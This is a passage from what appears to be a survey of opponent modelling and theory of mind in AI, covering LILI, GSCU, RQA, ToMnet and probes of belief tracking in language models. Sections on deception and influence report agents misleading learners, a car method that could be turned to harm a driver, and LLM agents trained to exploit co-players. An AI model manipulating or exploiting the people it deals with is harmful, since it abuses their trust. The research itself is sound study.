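| One person and one machine, Pipeline | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = 0.039) | 173.7 (p = 0.0039) |
| Two people and one machine, Forced Coordination | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = 0.035) | 423.0 (p = 0.035) |

In both kitchens, different players must complete a chain of actions before the team can earn anything. The clearest result is against GAMMA in the Pipeline kitchen, with p = 0.0039. With ten participants, this is the smallest value that a two-sided version of the test can give after correcting for two comparisons, so probably every participant scored higher with IBTS. The other three p-values are close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and Sheng and Paleja corrected for the two comparisons within each kitchen but not for the number of kitchens.

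The study can't show how much the embedding contributed. IBTS differs from the other two agents in its training teams, its bonus and its encoder, and Sheng and Paleja didn't pair people with a version that lacked only the encoder. Their simulations suggest that the training rewards matter a lot, since IBTS had its clearest lead in the Pipeline kitchen, where reward is hard to find by chance. In a two-player kitchen with an onion supply close to the pot, an agent trained only with copies of itself scored 801, compared with 776 for IBTS.

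Sheng and Paleja also used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to simulate partners with agreeable, extraverted and neurotic personalities. IBTS averaged 187 points with these partners, compared with 159 for GAMMA, 134 for MEP and 111 for fictitious co-play. In questionnaires after the games, however, human participants reported less trust in the machine teammates than in their human ones.

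## Agents that change in response to the observer

People usually adjust to a machine teammate over several rounds, and so do machines that are still learning. More evidence can make the embedding of a fixed policy more accurate, but an embedding can go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose a cook carries onions for nine episodes and switches to washing plates in the tenth. An encoder that averages over all ten episodes still places the cook near the onion carriers, so the ego agent also goes to wash plates.

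Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, call this problem *policy drift*. They add that the other agent may also be modelling the ego agent, so a full model would have to include what the other agent expects the ego agent to do, and so on without end. Their method avoids inferring the other agent's policy from behaviour by letting each agent read the other's policy as source code, which a human partner can't supply.

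The ego agent often causes the other agent's policy to change. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes for no apparent reason. The driver behind slows down the first time but overtakes the next time they meet. The car's data about the driver were accurate when it collected them, but its braking made them out of date.

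MeLIBA's changing latent variable can track shifts within a game, and Petran and Edelkamp's tracker reacts to the ego agent from one step to the next. Xie and colleagues instead studied agents that change between episodes.

### Predicting the next strategy

Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an episode and may then change it in response to what happened. The encoder takes the ego agent's record of the previous episode, τⁱ⁻¹, and outputs an embedding of the strategy it expects in episode i:

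zⁱ = f(τⁱ⁻¹)

The decoder receives this embedding with the ego agent's state and action, and predicts the next state and reward. Training maximises

J = Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁ⁱ, rₜⁱ | sₜⁱ, aₜⁱ, zⁱ)

A summary of the last episode improves this score only if it helps predict the next one. LILI needs no data from the other agent, because that agent's strategy affects the states and rewards that the ego agent experiences.

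The ego agent's policy, π(a | s, zⁱ), learns to maximise reward over many episodes:

Σᵢ γⁱ E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zⁱ)]

The inner sum covers the steps of one episode, and γ here discounts whole episodes instead of steps. An action that leads the other agent to a more convenient strategy gets credit for the rewards that follow, and LILI has no special bonus for influencing the other agent. Unlike in LIAM, the critic's loss also trains the encoder.

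Suppose a partner in the cooking game either washes plates, which lets the ego agent earn 10 points in an episode, or carries onions, which lets it earn 4. The partner is carrying onions in this episode. It will wash plates in the next only if the ego agent stacks the dirty plates by the sink in this one, which lowers the ego agent's score by 3 points.

An agent that considers one episode at a time never stacks the plates, because stacking would earn it 1 point instead of 4. With γ = 0.9, its total is 4 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 + …, or 40. An agent that always stacks the plates earns 1 point in the first episode and 7 in each later one, for a total of 64. Stacking loses 3 points now and adds 6 in the next episode, so it raises the total whenever 6γ is more than 3. To discover this, the ego agent has to stack the plates by chance during training, and the encoder has to learn which strategy comes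 next.

### Trapping a target and blocking a puck

In a simulated task called Point Mass, the ego agent tries to get close to a hidden target on a circle. After each episode, the target moves one step clockwise if the ego agent finished inside the circle and one step anticlockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that considered only the current episode followed the target accurately. The full version learned to alternate between finishing inside and outside the circle, which kept the target near the ego agent's starting point.

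Full LILI's final reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that knew the target's position and −5.05 for the same reinforcement learning algorithm without an embedding. LILI performed well when the target's steps varied at random, but less well when the target's moves depended on many past episodes. With a dependence on the last 11 episodes, LILI scored −4.49, not much better than the −5.16 of the algorithm without an embedding.

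The other simulations tested prediction but not influence, because every strategy the other agent could use was equally good for the ego agent. In a simple driving task, another car moves into whichever lane the ego agent used last time. LILI learned to pass it reliably, while the best methods that couldn't predict the lane succeeded about half the time. In a more realistic driving simulator, LILI took longer to learn but also ended up passing every time. During training, a collision often made it lose track of which lane the other car would take next, and a run of failures followed.

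Xie and colleagues also trained one robot arm to block another's shots in air hockey. The striker aims left, middle or right, and always changes its aim away from where the blocker last ended up. A blocker moving at random stopped 18 per cent of shots. Without an embedding, the blocker learned to defend one half of the table and stopped 44 per cent. With LILI, it stopped 91 of the last 100 shots.

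The blocker earned an extra point for stopping a shot on the left. When the blocker used a version of LILI that considered one episode at a time, the striker aimed equally often in all three directions. When it used full LILI, the striker aimed left 41 per cent of the time. The maximum possible was 50 per cent, because the striker never aims in the same direction twice in a row. The blocker's average reward rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

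One expert human player, who also aimed away from the last block, then took 40 shots at each of two blockers. The single-episode version of LILI stopped 29, and the blocker without an embedding stopped 18. Full LILI wasn't robust enough for this test because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when human shots were imprecise. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that LILI can predict a person's behavior, but no evidence that it can influence that behavior.

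The target, the car and the striker all change by fixed rules, so each still follows a fixed policy when viewed over many episodes. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other agents may be less predictable, especially if they use reinforcement learning.

### Keeping a safe strategy in reserve

LILI acts on a single prediction with no measure of confidence. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) introduced GSCU, which keeps a probability distribution over the opponent's embedding and updates it during play. Before play, GSCU learns a space of policy embeddings and trains one network to give a best response to any point in that space. During play, it chooses between this "greedy" response and a fixed conservative policy.

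An *adversarial bandit algorithm* makes the choice. Such algorithms choose repeatedly between options whose rewards may change in any way. A standard one, Exp3, picks option k with probability proportional to exp(ηGₖ), where Gₖ is the option's estimated total reward so far and η controls how strongly the algorithm favours options with higher estimates. The agent sees only the reward of the option it picked, so Exp3 divides that reward by the probability of picking it. A reward of 1 from an option with a 25 per cent chance therefore counts as 4, which makes up for the times the agent didn't try it.

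If the opponent changes and GSCU's belief about the opponent's embedding lags behind, greedy play earns less and the bandit algorithm shifts towards the conservative policy. This shift depends on the rewards rather than on how uncertain the belief is, even though GSCU stands for "Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain".

Fu and colleagues show that switching in this way has a better guarantee on *regret* than always using either policy. Regret is the reward an agent misses by not making the best choice in hindsight. The usual definition treats the opponent's moves as fixed, but an opponent that reacts might have moved differently if the agent had always played safe. Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker and predator-prey against familiar, unfamiliar and adapting opponents, and report that it outperformed earlier methods. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against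 Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* later combined the same three elements (an embedding, a Bayesian belief and a bandit algorithm) and also proved a bound on regret.

An observer must also be able to revise its belief when an opponent changes. Suppose it considers two types of opponent, and long experience has reduced the probability of one of them to one in a million. If the opponent switches to that type, and each new action is four times as likely under that type as under the other, the observer needs ten actions to reach even odds. If it keeps the probability of each type at 1 per cent or higher, it needs only four. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) uses a minimum of this kind and also lets the types themselves change slowly as data arrive. In twelve small games, its method had the lowest total regret after a switch among the online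 methods tested.

### Limiting how fast the embedding moves

An embedding that changes too readily has the opposite problem, because a single odd move can look like a new strategy. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, penalise abrupt changes. A recurrent encoder takes in the state and both agents' actions, and outputs a bell curve with mean μₜ and variance Σₜ. A decoder takes a sample zₜ from it, the state s and a possible action a of the ego agent, and predicts the other agent's action a′. The loss at each step is

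L = −log p(a′ | a, s, zₜ) + β KL(N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(zₜ₋₁, σ²))

The second term measures how far the new embedding's distribution is from a Gaussian centred on the previous embedding. If both distributions have standard deviation σ, moving the mean by σ in one dimension adds 0.5β to the loss, and moving it by 4σ adds 8β. The encoder therefore learns to change the embedding by a large amount only when this improves its predictions considerably.

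The method, RQA, uses the model to consider the other agent's interests without seeing its rewards. The ego agent has a function Q(a, a′) that estimates its own future reward from both agents' actions (leaving out the state for brevity). RQA evaluates the same function with the roles swapped, much as Self-Other Modelling does with a policy:

Q_coop = Q(a, a′) + αQ(â′, a)

Here â′ is the predicted response to a, and α sets the weight on the other agent's reward. Subtracting the second term instead of adding it gives a hostile policy.

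In Morri and colleagues' version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. With these payoffs as Q and α = 1, the cooperative policy values each outcome at the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6, while defecting against one is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 + 4 = 4, while defecting against one is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore keeps cooperating with a partner that exploits it. In the experiment, it earned 0.7 points a round while a PPO agent earned 3.7.

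RQA therefore adds up how far the value of the other agent's actions falls below the value expected from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, RQA uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then returns to cooperation. Morri and colleagues paired this switching agent with a PPO agent that was still learning. The table gives the two agents' combined reward.

| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO and pretrained RQA | PPO and RQA learning together | Maximum |
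|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

In the first two games, RQA brought the PPO agent to almost perfect cooperation. In the traveller's dilemma, where a player scores higher by naming a slightly lower number than the other player, the improvement when both agents were learning was within the margins of error.

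The benefit of switching was less clear in a game where apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and cleaning earns no points. Two PPO agents collected 14 points, PPO with the switching agent collected 16, and PPO with the purely cooperative agent collected 18, with error margins of up to 5. Punishment may help less when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. These comparisons test RQA as a whole, so they don't show how much the penalty on moving the embedding contributes.

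### Misleading the encoder

An opponent that knows an observer is learning from its behaviour can deliberately mislead the observer. Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare such an opponent to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone bets against him. They studied learners that choose whichever action would have earned the most against all of the opponent's past moves.

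In one game, the learner guesses whether its opponent will play A or B, gaining a point if it is right and losing a point if it is wrong. It can also decline to guess, for a tiny reward. The opponent gains whatever the learner loses on a guess, and alternates between B and A, starting with B. Whenever the opponent has played B once more than A, the learner guesses B and the opponent plays A. When the counts are equal, the learner declines, except in the first round, when it wrongly guesses A. Over 100 rounds the opponent gains 51 points. With a fixed strategy that the learner knew, the opponent would earn nothing at best.

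Ahmadi and colleagues call this difference the *deception bonus*. It can be arbitrarily large in some games and is zero in others, such as those where the learner has an action that is best whatever the opponent does. They also prove that finding even an approximately best deception against this kind of learner is NP-hard, though a profitable one can be very simple, as the alternating trick shows.

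An encoder that processes moves in order could learn to recognise a pool shark's alternation between good and bad play, but an averaging encoder like Grover and colleagues' could miss it. Even an encoder that processes moves in order may still fail to recognise a pool shark if every player in its training population was consistently good or consistently bad.

Some researchers build agents to exploit how other agents learn. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a method for steering the other agent's beliefs. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026) describes a player that has inside information about how its opponent explores and uses it to distort the estimates the opponent learns from.

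In Kuhn poker, an opponent can trick the ego agent by changing its policy after the ego agent has adapted to it. Against the opponent in the earlier example, which always bluffs with the Jack, the ego agent's best response never bets and earns 0.17 chips a hand. If the opponent suddenly stops bluffing, the same strategy loses 0.17 chips a hand. An equilibrium strategy, which does as well as possible in the worst case, loses at most 0.06 chips a hand.

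Compared with equilibrium play, the opponent loses 0.22 chips per bluffing hand once the ego agent has adapted, then gains 0.11 chips per hand after the switch until the ego agent detects it. The opponent therefore gains overall only if detection takes more than twice as many hands as it spent bluffing against the adapted strategy. Detection takes longer when the ego agent's embedding of the opponent changes slowly.

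### Limiting the loss and testing the opponent

GSCU's conservative policy is one defence against such tricks. Another is to limit how much an opponent can gain even if the model is wrong. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, note that a best response to an estimated opponent has no safety guarantee, while an equilibrium strategy gives up the chance to exploit weak play. Their search method moves smoothly between the two and has a proven upper limit on its *exploitability*, the most that any opponent could gain against it.

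The poker player can compromise by tossing a coin before each hand to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. It then earns 0.06 chips a hand from the constant bluffer and loses at most 0.11 a hand to any opponent. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, similarly seek low regret against several classes of opponent without being exploitable.

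The ego agent can also act to learn more about the other agent. Shukla and colleagues prove that one model can predict the data from current play better than another yet lead to worse decisions after the opponent changes. This can happen when two behaviours look identical under the ego agent's current actions but require different responses later. The proof constructs one such case and doesn't show how common the problem is.

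In the poker example, the ego agent never bets, so it never finds out how often the opponent calls a bet with a Queen. An occasional bluff with the Jack would reveal this. If the opponent still calls with a Queen 40 per cent of the time, each test costs 0.1 chips on average. If the opponent has stopped calling with a Queen, each bluff gains 0.5 chips, so the gains can easily outweigh the cost of a few tests. *RevengeBench* (2026) similarly recovers the decision rules of opponents that are computer programs, both by interacting with them and from recordings. However, an opponent that recognises a test can respond misleadingly.

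### Whose interests the influence serves

LILI's objective contains only the ego agent's reward, so in the cooking example the calculation would be the same even if the partner hated washing plates or earned less by doing it. Xie and colleagues describe a car that first gains a speeding driver's trust and then slows the driver down near roadworks, which is probably good for everyone. The same method would work with any other reward, including one that leads the car to harm the driver.

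Influencing another agent can benefit both agents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how agents trained independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting, while agents that accounted for each other's learning arrived at tit-for-tat, which cooperates until the other player defects. RQA's switching agent also left the PPO agent better off than another PPO agent would have, even though it used punishment to do so.

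In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models trained to steer other learning models exploited them in all three games tested. Co-players that began by defecting needed a longer period of cooperation before the trained model could exploit them.

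## Whether encoders represent false beliefs

A *false belief* is an internal estimate of the world that differs from the true state, such as a pool player's belief that the shark across the table is a beginner. To predict what someone with a false belief will do, an observer has to set aside some of what it knows. Psychologists study this skill with the *Sally-Anne test*, in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who has watched this has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Wimmer and Perner, who pioneered such tests in 1983, found that children can reason about beliefs like Sally's by the ages of four to six.

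Three kinds of evidence can suggest that a neural network represents Sally's belief. The network may correctly predict that she will look in the basket. A probe may decode from the network's internal activity where she thinks the marble is. Finally, changing that information inside the network may change where it predicts she will look. This causal test is the most demanding, because a shortcut may be enough for a correct prediction and a probe can find information that the network never uses.

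### A Sally-Anne test in a gridworld

Infants and apes can't say what another person believes, so researchers measure where they look in anticipation of that person's next move. Rabinowitz and colleagues took the same approach with ToMnet, a network that learns to characterise agents, because it predicted only behaviour.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that had to step on a subgoal and then consume a preferred object. To create false beliefs, they added a 10 per cent chance that the four other objects would randomly swap places when the agent reached the subgoal. An agent with a 5 × 5 view notices a swap only within two squares of itself. If the swap happens farther away, the agent's next move stays the same, and it may head for a square that no longer holds its preferred object. The agents had trained in mazes with swaps, so they had learned to correct such mistakes later in the episode.

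ToMnet was trained on 40 of these agents and tested on another 40. Its input showed the whole maze, including the swaps that the agents missed, but not how far the agents could see.

In the first test, an agent that preferred the blue object saw it, walked away to the subgoal and then had the chance to turn back left. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how much a swap reduced the probability of turning back:

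reduction = [P(left | no swap) − P(left | swap)] / P(left | no swap)

For example, if the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the reduction is 75 per cent. The agents' own probability of turning back dropped sharply when they could see the swap and didn't change when they couldn't. ToMnet predicted the same pattern.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then used ordinary mazes and compared what happened with and without a swap at the same moment. Again, the agents' next moves often changed after a visible swap but not after a hidden one. ToMnet's predictions also changed most for nearby swaps, but they still changed a little when the agent couldn't see the swap. This means ToMnet had learned a gradual limit to the agents' sight, although the true limit was sharp.

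One reason may be that few training samples bear on this boundary. Each sample covers a random moment in an episode. If an episode lasts 20 steps, about one sample in 20 falls on the moment when the agent reaches the subgoal, and a tenth of those include a swap, so only about one sample in 200 would show an agent's immediate reaction to a swap.

ToMnet did even better with a population of agents whose fields of view varied in size. It had to infer from past episodes how far each agent could see, and correctly predicted that distant swaps would affect agents with a 9 × 9 view more than those with a 3 × 3 view. It also predicted that agents would correct their course some time after a hidden swap.

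A ToMnet that had never seen a swap in training showed the same pattern in its predictions on the swap tests, so it can't have learned the pattern by memorising what agents do after swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that a network can learn this much about false beliefs just by watching competent agents whose view is limited. They did not attribute this to ToMnet's architecture, which they considered very simple.

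However, an agent's next move is an imperfect sign of what it believes. Rabinowitz and colleagues noticed that agents with larger views were often slow to react. In one example, a swap put the preferred object just above an agent with a 5 × 5 view, and the agent became only slightly more likely to move up. One step later, it almost always turned towards the object. Its first move alone would suggest that it had not noticed the swap.

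### Predicting the belief itself

To predict beliefs directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues first gave each agent an extra output that reported its beliefs about where each object was. For each of the five objects, including the subgoal, this output gave a probability for each of the 121 squares and for the object being gone. They trained the agents to make these reports by comparing the reports with the true locations.

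ToMnet then received a *belief-prediction head*, an extra output layer trained to match the agents' reports from their behaviour alone. If bₖ(s) is the probability that the agent gives to object k being at location s, and b̂ₖ(s) is ToMnet's prediction of that probability, the loss is

L_belief = −Σₖ Σₛ bₖ(s) log b̂ₖ(s)

This loss penalises ToMnet for basing its predictions on information the agent lacks. Suppose an agent hasn't seen a swap and assigns a probability of 0.9 to the blue object's old square. If ToMnet also assigns that square 0.9, the square adds 0.09 to the loss. If ToMnet assigns it only 0.05 because its input shows the object moving, the square adds 2.70.

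Swaps happen only 10 per cent of the time, so a well-calibrated agent in this position should be about 90 per cent confident that the object is still there.

ToMnet learned that agents with smaller fields of view were more likely to report false beliefs. Here too, its predictions reflected a gradual rather than a sharp limit on how far agents could see, and the pattern again held when the training data contained no swaps.

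These results show that an agent's reported beliefs can be predicted from its behaviour and the state of the maze, but not that those beliefs affect its behaviour. The agent's report and its policy are separate outputs of the same recurrent network, so the report doesn't cause the agent's next move. Similarly, ToMnet's belief and action predictions branch off from shared layers, and the action prediction doesn't use the predicted belief.

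The method also needs labels that are rarely available outside a simulation. A developer can add a belief output to an artificial agent, but a human partner reveals only a few beliefs, usually by talking. The number of possible beliefs is another problem. Five objects in a small maze already require 610 probabilities at each step, and a cook in a real kitchen could be wrong about far more things. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested learning an embedding of the agent's beliefs that an observer could query for a particular belief.

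They also suggested that an observer could learn from its own beliefs, although these might be biased. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, developed this idea with an adapted version of ToMnet's design. Their network learned to attribute beliefs using labels from the observer's own decisions. It learned to predict actions and intentions accurately sooner when it learned about beliefs at the same time. Learning about beliefs helped even when the observed agent had a different body from the observer's, and it helped most with behaviour that depended on beliefs.

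Another option is to do without belief labels. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) treats beliefs as hidden variables that help explain actions. Some of its tests use standard text benchmarks, where each story has a single step and only a few possible beliefs.

### Belief or distance?

A predictor could pass the gridworld test without representing any belief. Even in mazes without swaps, agents ignore distant objects they have never seen. ToMnet could learn from this that distant squares have little effect on an agent's next move. It would then correctly keep its prediction the same when a distant object moves.

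The first test's measure can't rule this out, because the reduction is zero for any predictor that ignores distant squares, whether or not it predicts that the agent will return to the blue object's old location.

ToMnet must have learned more than a single fixed distance, because its predictions depended on how far each agent could see. The predictions also allowed for agents correcting their mistakes later. But a rule such as "changes outside this agent's range affect it only later" would produce both results without recording where the agent thinks the blue object is.

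In these mazes, an agent sees everything inside its window and nothing outside it, so the objects it cannot see are always the distant ones. A better test would separate visibility from distance. For example, a wall could hide a swap one square away, or an agent could walk past the blue object's new location after a hidden swap and then move out of range again. A predictor that relied on distance alone would get both cases wrong. Editing ToMnet's mental state embedding would provide causal evidence. If changing the stored location of the blue object also changed the predicted route, ToMnet would be using something much like a belief.

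In the collection edited by Alon and colleagues, Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin also gave a false-belief test to ToMnet-N, their rebuilt version of ToMnet. They attribute its success mainly to patterns in the training data, and say that about a tenth of that data consisted of false-belief scenarios.

ToMnet's no-swap result weakens this explanation. If ToMnet had succeeded because it practiced on false-belief scenarios, removing the swaps should have made its predictions worse. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin don't report a version of ToMnet-N trained without such scenarios, so their network may depend on that practice more than ToMnet did. ToMnet-N also has no mental state net, so the two networks may solve the task differently.

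The no-swap result doesn't resolve the broader objection, because a network can learn the distance rule without training on any swaps. ToMnet clearly generalised beyond its training data, but the experiments don't show whether it did so by representing beliefs.

### Beliefs about beliefs

"Oliver thinks the ball is in the box" describes a *first-order* belief. "Jack thinks that Oliver thinks the ball is in the box" describes a *second-order* belief, and adding another person makes it third-order. A network that has learned a general concept of belief, and not just a rule for one kind of question, might handle these nested beliefs without further training.

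In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) tested this with ToMNN, a transformer that reads short stories about characters who move objects between containers and meet one another. They trained it from scratch on first-order questions only until it answered nearly all of them correctly, and then asked it second- and third-order questions. The table shows its accuracy in five of the settings with three containers, where random guessing would score 33 per cent.

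| Characters | Interactions between characters | Second-order accuracy | Third-order accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 78.7% | 69.3% |
| 5 | 6 | 70.0% | 64.1% |
| 6 | 7 | 65.9% | 63.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 61.9% | 57.4% |
| 6 | 9 | 55.8% | 45.7% |

This network had 370 million parameters. One with 80 million did about as well, and accuracy levelled off above 80 per cent at about a billion parameters. Wang and Wang conclude that networks can progress to higher-order beliefs without first acquiring general knowledge or reasoning skills. Accuracy fell most between first- and second-order questions, which they compare to how children develop.

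But random guessing is a weak baseline. Suppose the question is where Jack thinks Oliver thinks the ball is, and the network answers with where Oliver thinks it is. This shortcut uses only first-order skills, and it gives the right answer whenever Jack is right about Oliver. It would also explain why accuracy drops a lot at the second order but less at the third, since ignoring two names isn't much harder than ignoring one.

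With four containers, chance accuracy fell from 33 to 25 per cent but second-order accuracy hardly changed, which also suggests that the network wasn't guessing. It seems to have followed a consistent rule, which could be nested reasoning or the shortcut. Scoring only the questions where the two give different answers would help tell them apart.

### Decoding beliefs from language models

Language models learn to predict text and have no component designed to encode other agents, but they must track what characters know to continue many stories correctly. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this information in Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each.

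Zhu and colleagues used a story in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers followed the story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" and recorded the model's internal activity. They then trained linear probes to predict from this activity whether the statement was true in reality and whether it was true from Noor's point of view.

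Many of Mistral's attention heads, the components that move information between words, indicated whether the statement was true. Most did not indicate whether Noor believed it, but some in the middle layers predicted this with over 80 per cent accuracy. Nguyen's review in Alon and colleagues' collection reports that even a model with 70 million parameters accurately represents how things really are in such stories, and that larger models do better in probing tests.

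Being able to decode a belief is weak evidence that the model uses it. The story states whether Noor saw the swap, so a representation that preserves enough of the text will contain her belief in some form. Zhu and colleagues therefore also changed the activity of the most informative heads while the model answered questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. "Both" means the model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

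| Model and change to its activity | Character saw the event | Character didn't see it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no change | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral, away from "true in reality" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral, towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, no change | 73 | 47 | 37 |
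| DeepSeek, towards "true for the character, false in reality" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Random changes had almost no effect, so the direction mattered. The best direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs. This is causal evidence that something in these heads influences how the model answers questions about beliefs. The same direction also raised accuracy on false beliefs from 30 to 40 per cent when the model had to predict what the character would do next.

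Part of the effect looks like a general push towards answering that characters are mistaken. DeepSeek gained 27 points on false beliefs but lost 10 on true ones, and it answered both versions correctly almost no more often than before. When Mistral had to infer a belief from an action, its accuracy rose from 22 to 44 per cent on false beliefs and fell from 91 to 61 per cent on true ones. Better belief tracking should improve accuracy on false beliefs without reducing it so much on true ones.

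### Following a belief through the network

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B arrives at such answers. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

Prakash and colleagues found that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels for Carla and the cup along with the label "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their labels lead the model back to "second drink", and this label then leads it to the word "coffee". They call each of these steps a *lookback*.

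To test this account, they used *activation patching*, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They wrote a second story in which the characters and containers appeared in the opposite order and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activity at the final word of this prompt into the original run.

When researchers copied the activity from layers after the 56th, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the answer to either story. At that stage, the copied activity must have contained the label "first drink" but not yet the word "tea".

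When Carla can't observe Bob, the model normally answers "unknown" if asked what she thinks is in his bottle. In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues gave the model a story in which she could observe him and copied its activity at the sentence about who can see whom into the story in which she couldn't. The model then named the drink.

This is much more specific causal evidence than a change in accuracy. The analysis also covers Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. However, the characters in these stories mostly lack information rather than hold false beliefs. Each fills a different container, so Carla doesn't know what is in Bob's bottle, but she isn't wrong about her own cup. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the set of stories that includes Noor's, where characters hold false beliefs.

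### Where belief separates from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) studied direct conflicts between belief and reality. A model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the facts.

A probe at the colour words perfectly distinguished belief from reality in one of the models studied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but this doesn't show that the model uses the distinction to answer. Steele and colleagues found a small set of directions in the activity that controls which colour the model names. Directions trained to control answers about belief also controlled answers about reality, with 87 to 95 per cent of their usual effect in three models. The part of the activity that determined the colour therefore wasn't specific to beliefs, even though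 a probe could find the distinction in the same place.

The model selected between belief and reality later, at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues took the model's activity on a sentence about someone's belief, which involved a different object and colour, and copied a small part of that activity into a question the model would normally answer with "red". The model switched to "blue" every time and never named the colour from the other sentence. The copied activity therefore changed whose view the model reported without supplying the new answer itself.

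Removing this part of the activity in OLMo-2-7B reduced the share of correct answers about belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed almost nothing. The experiments used only a few sentence patterns, so they don't show whether the same mechanism handles longer stories.

Steele and colleagues also showed that a model using a shortcut can easily appear to understand beliefs. A three-billion-parameter model answered 94 per cent of second-order questions correctly when the text mentioned only one colour, because it could copy that colour. When the text mentioned two colours, it answered 28 per cent correctly, which is worse than choosing between them at random.

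In a simpler task, the model had to work out what a character believed from which of two painters the character saw. Three models of this size could not do this reliably, while three with about seven billion parameters could. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character could know.

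### Whether the pieces form a theory

A model could answer every question about Sally correctly and still have no general account of how beliefs lead to actions. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for such an account in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. They argue that a theory of mind should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, apply across situations, and give the same account whether it is used to predict actions or explain them.

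In Muchovej and colleagues' first task, a character stands next to a box, with a basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open, given the character's beliefs and tastes and the true contents. The researchers used all 243 combinations of these, and in 216 of them the character's beliefs don't fully match the true contents.

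GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a model of human reasoning that used beliefs, desires and costs. A rule that always picks the box would match that model 85 per cent of the time, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Walking to the basket makes sense only if the character thinks the box holds nothing but a disliked fruit and the basket holds something better, which is true in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes. Still, GPT-4o agreed more with the human model than with the always-box rule.

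The second task had the same logical structure but was set at a film festival. One film starts in five minutes and the other in 90, and the character has beliefs about their genres. An observer that applied the same theory to both tasks should give matching answers. GPT-4o's action predictions in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48. Its inferences had a correlation of 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

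Muchovej and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4o's answers were consistent. If it attributed a character's action to a certain belief, it should predict the same action when given that belief. It often didn't, even when any belief that produced the action would have counted as correct. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o can approximate human judgements without a consistent theory behind them.

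The evidence that GPT-4o contradicts itself is stronger than the evidence from comparing the tasks. Waiting an extra 85 minutes may be much more of a burden than walking 50 steps, so a consistent observer could give different probabilities in the two tasks. Muchovej and colleagues deliberately didn't use people as the standard, so it is also unclear how closely human answers would match across the tasks.

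The results come from one old model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Muchovej and colleagues tested in November 2024. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared the parts of other language models involved in reasoning about minds with those involved in understanding what a speaker means in context. It found suggestive evidence that the two skills share mechanisms, as they partly do in the human brain.

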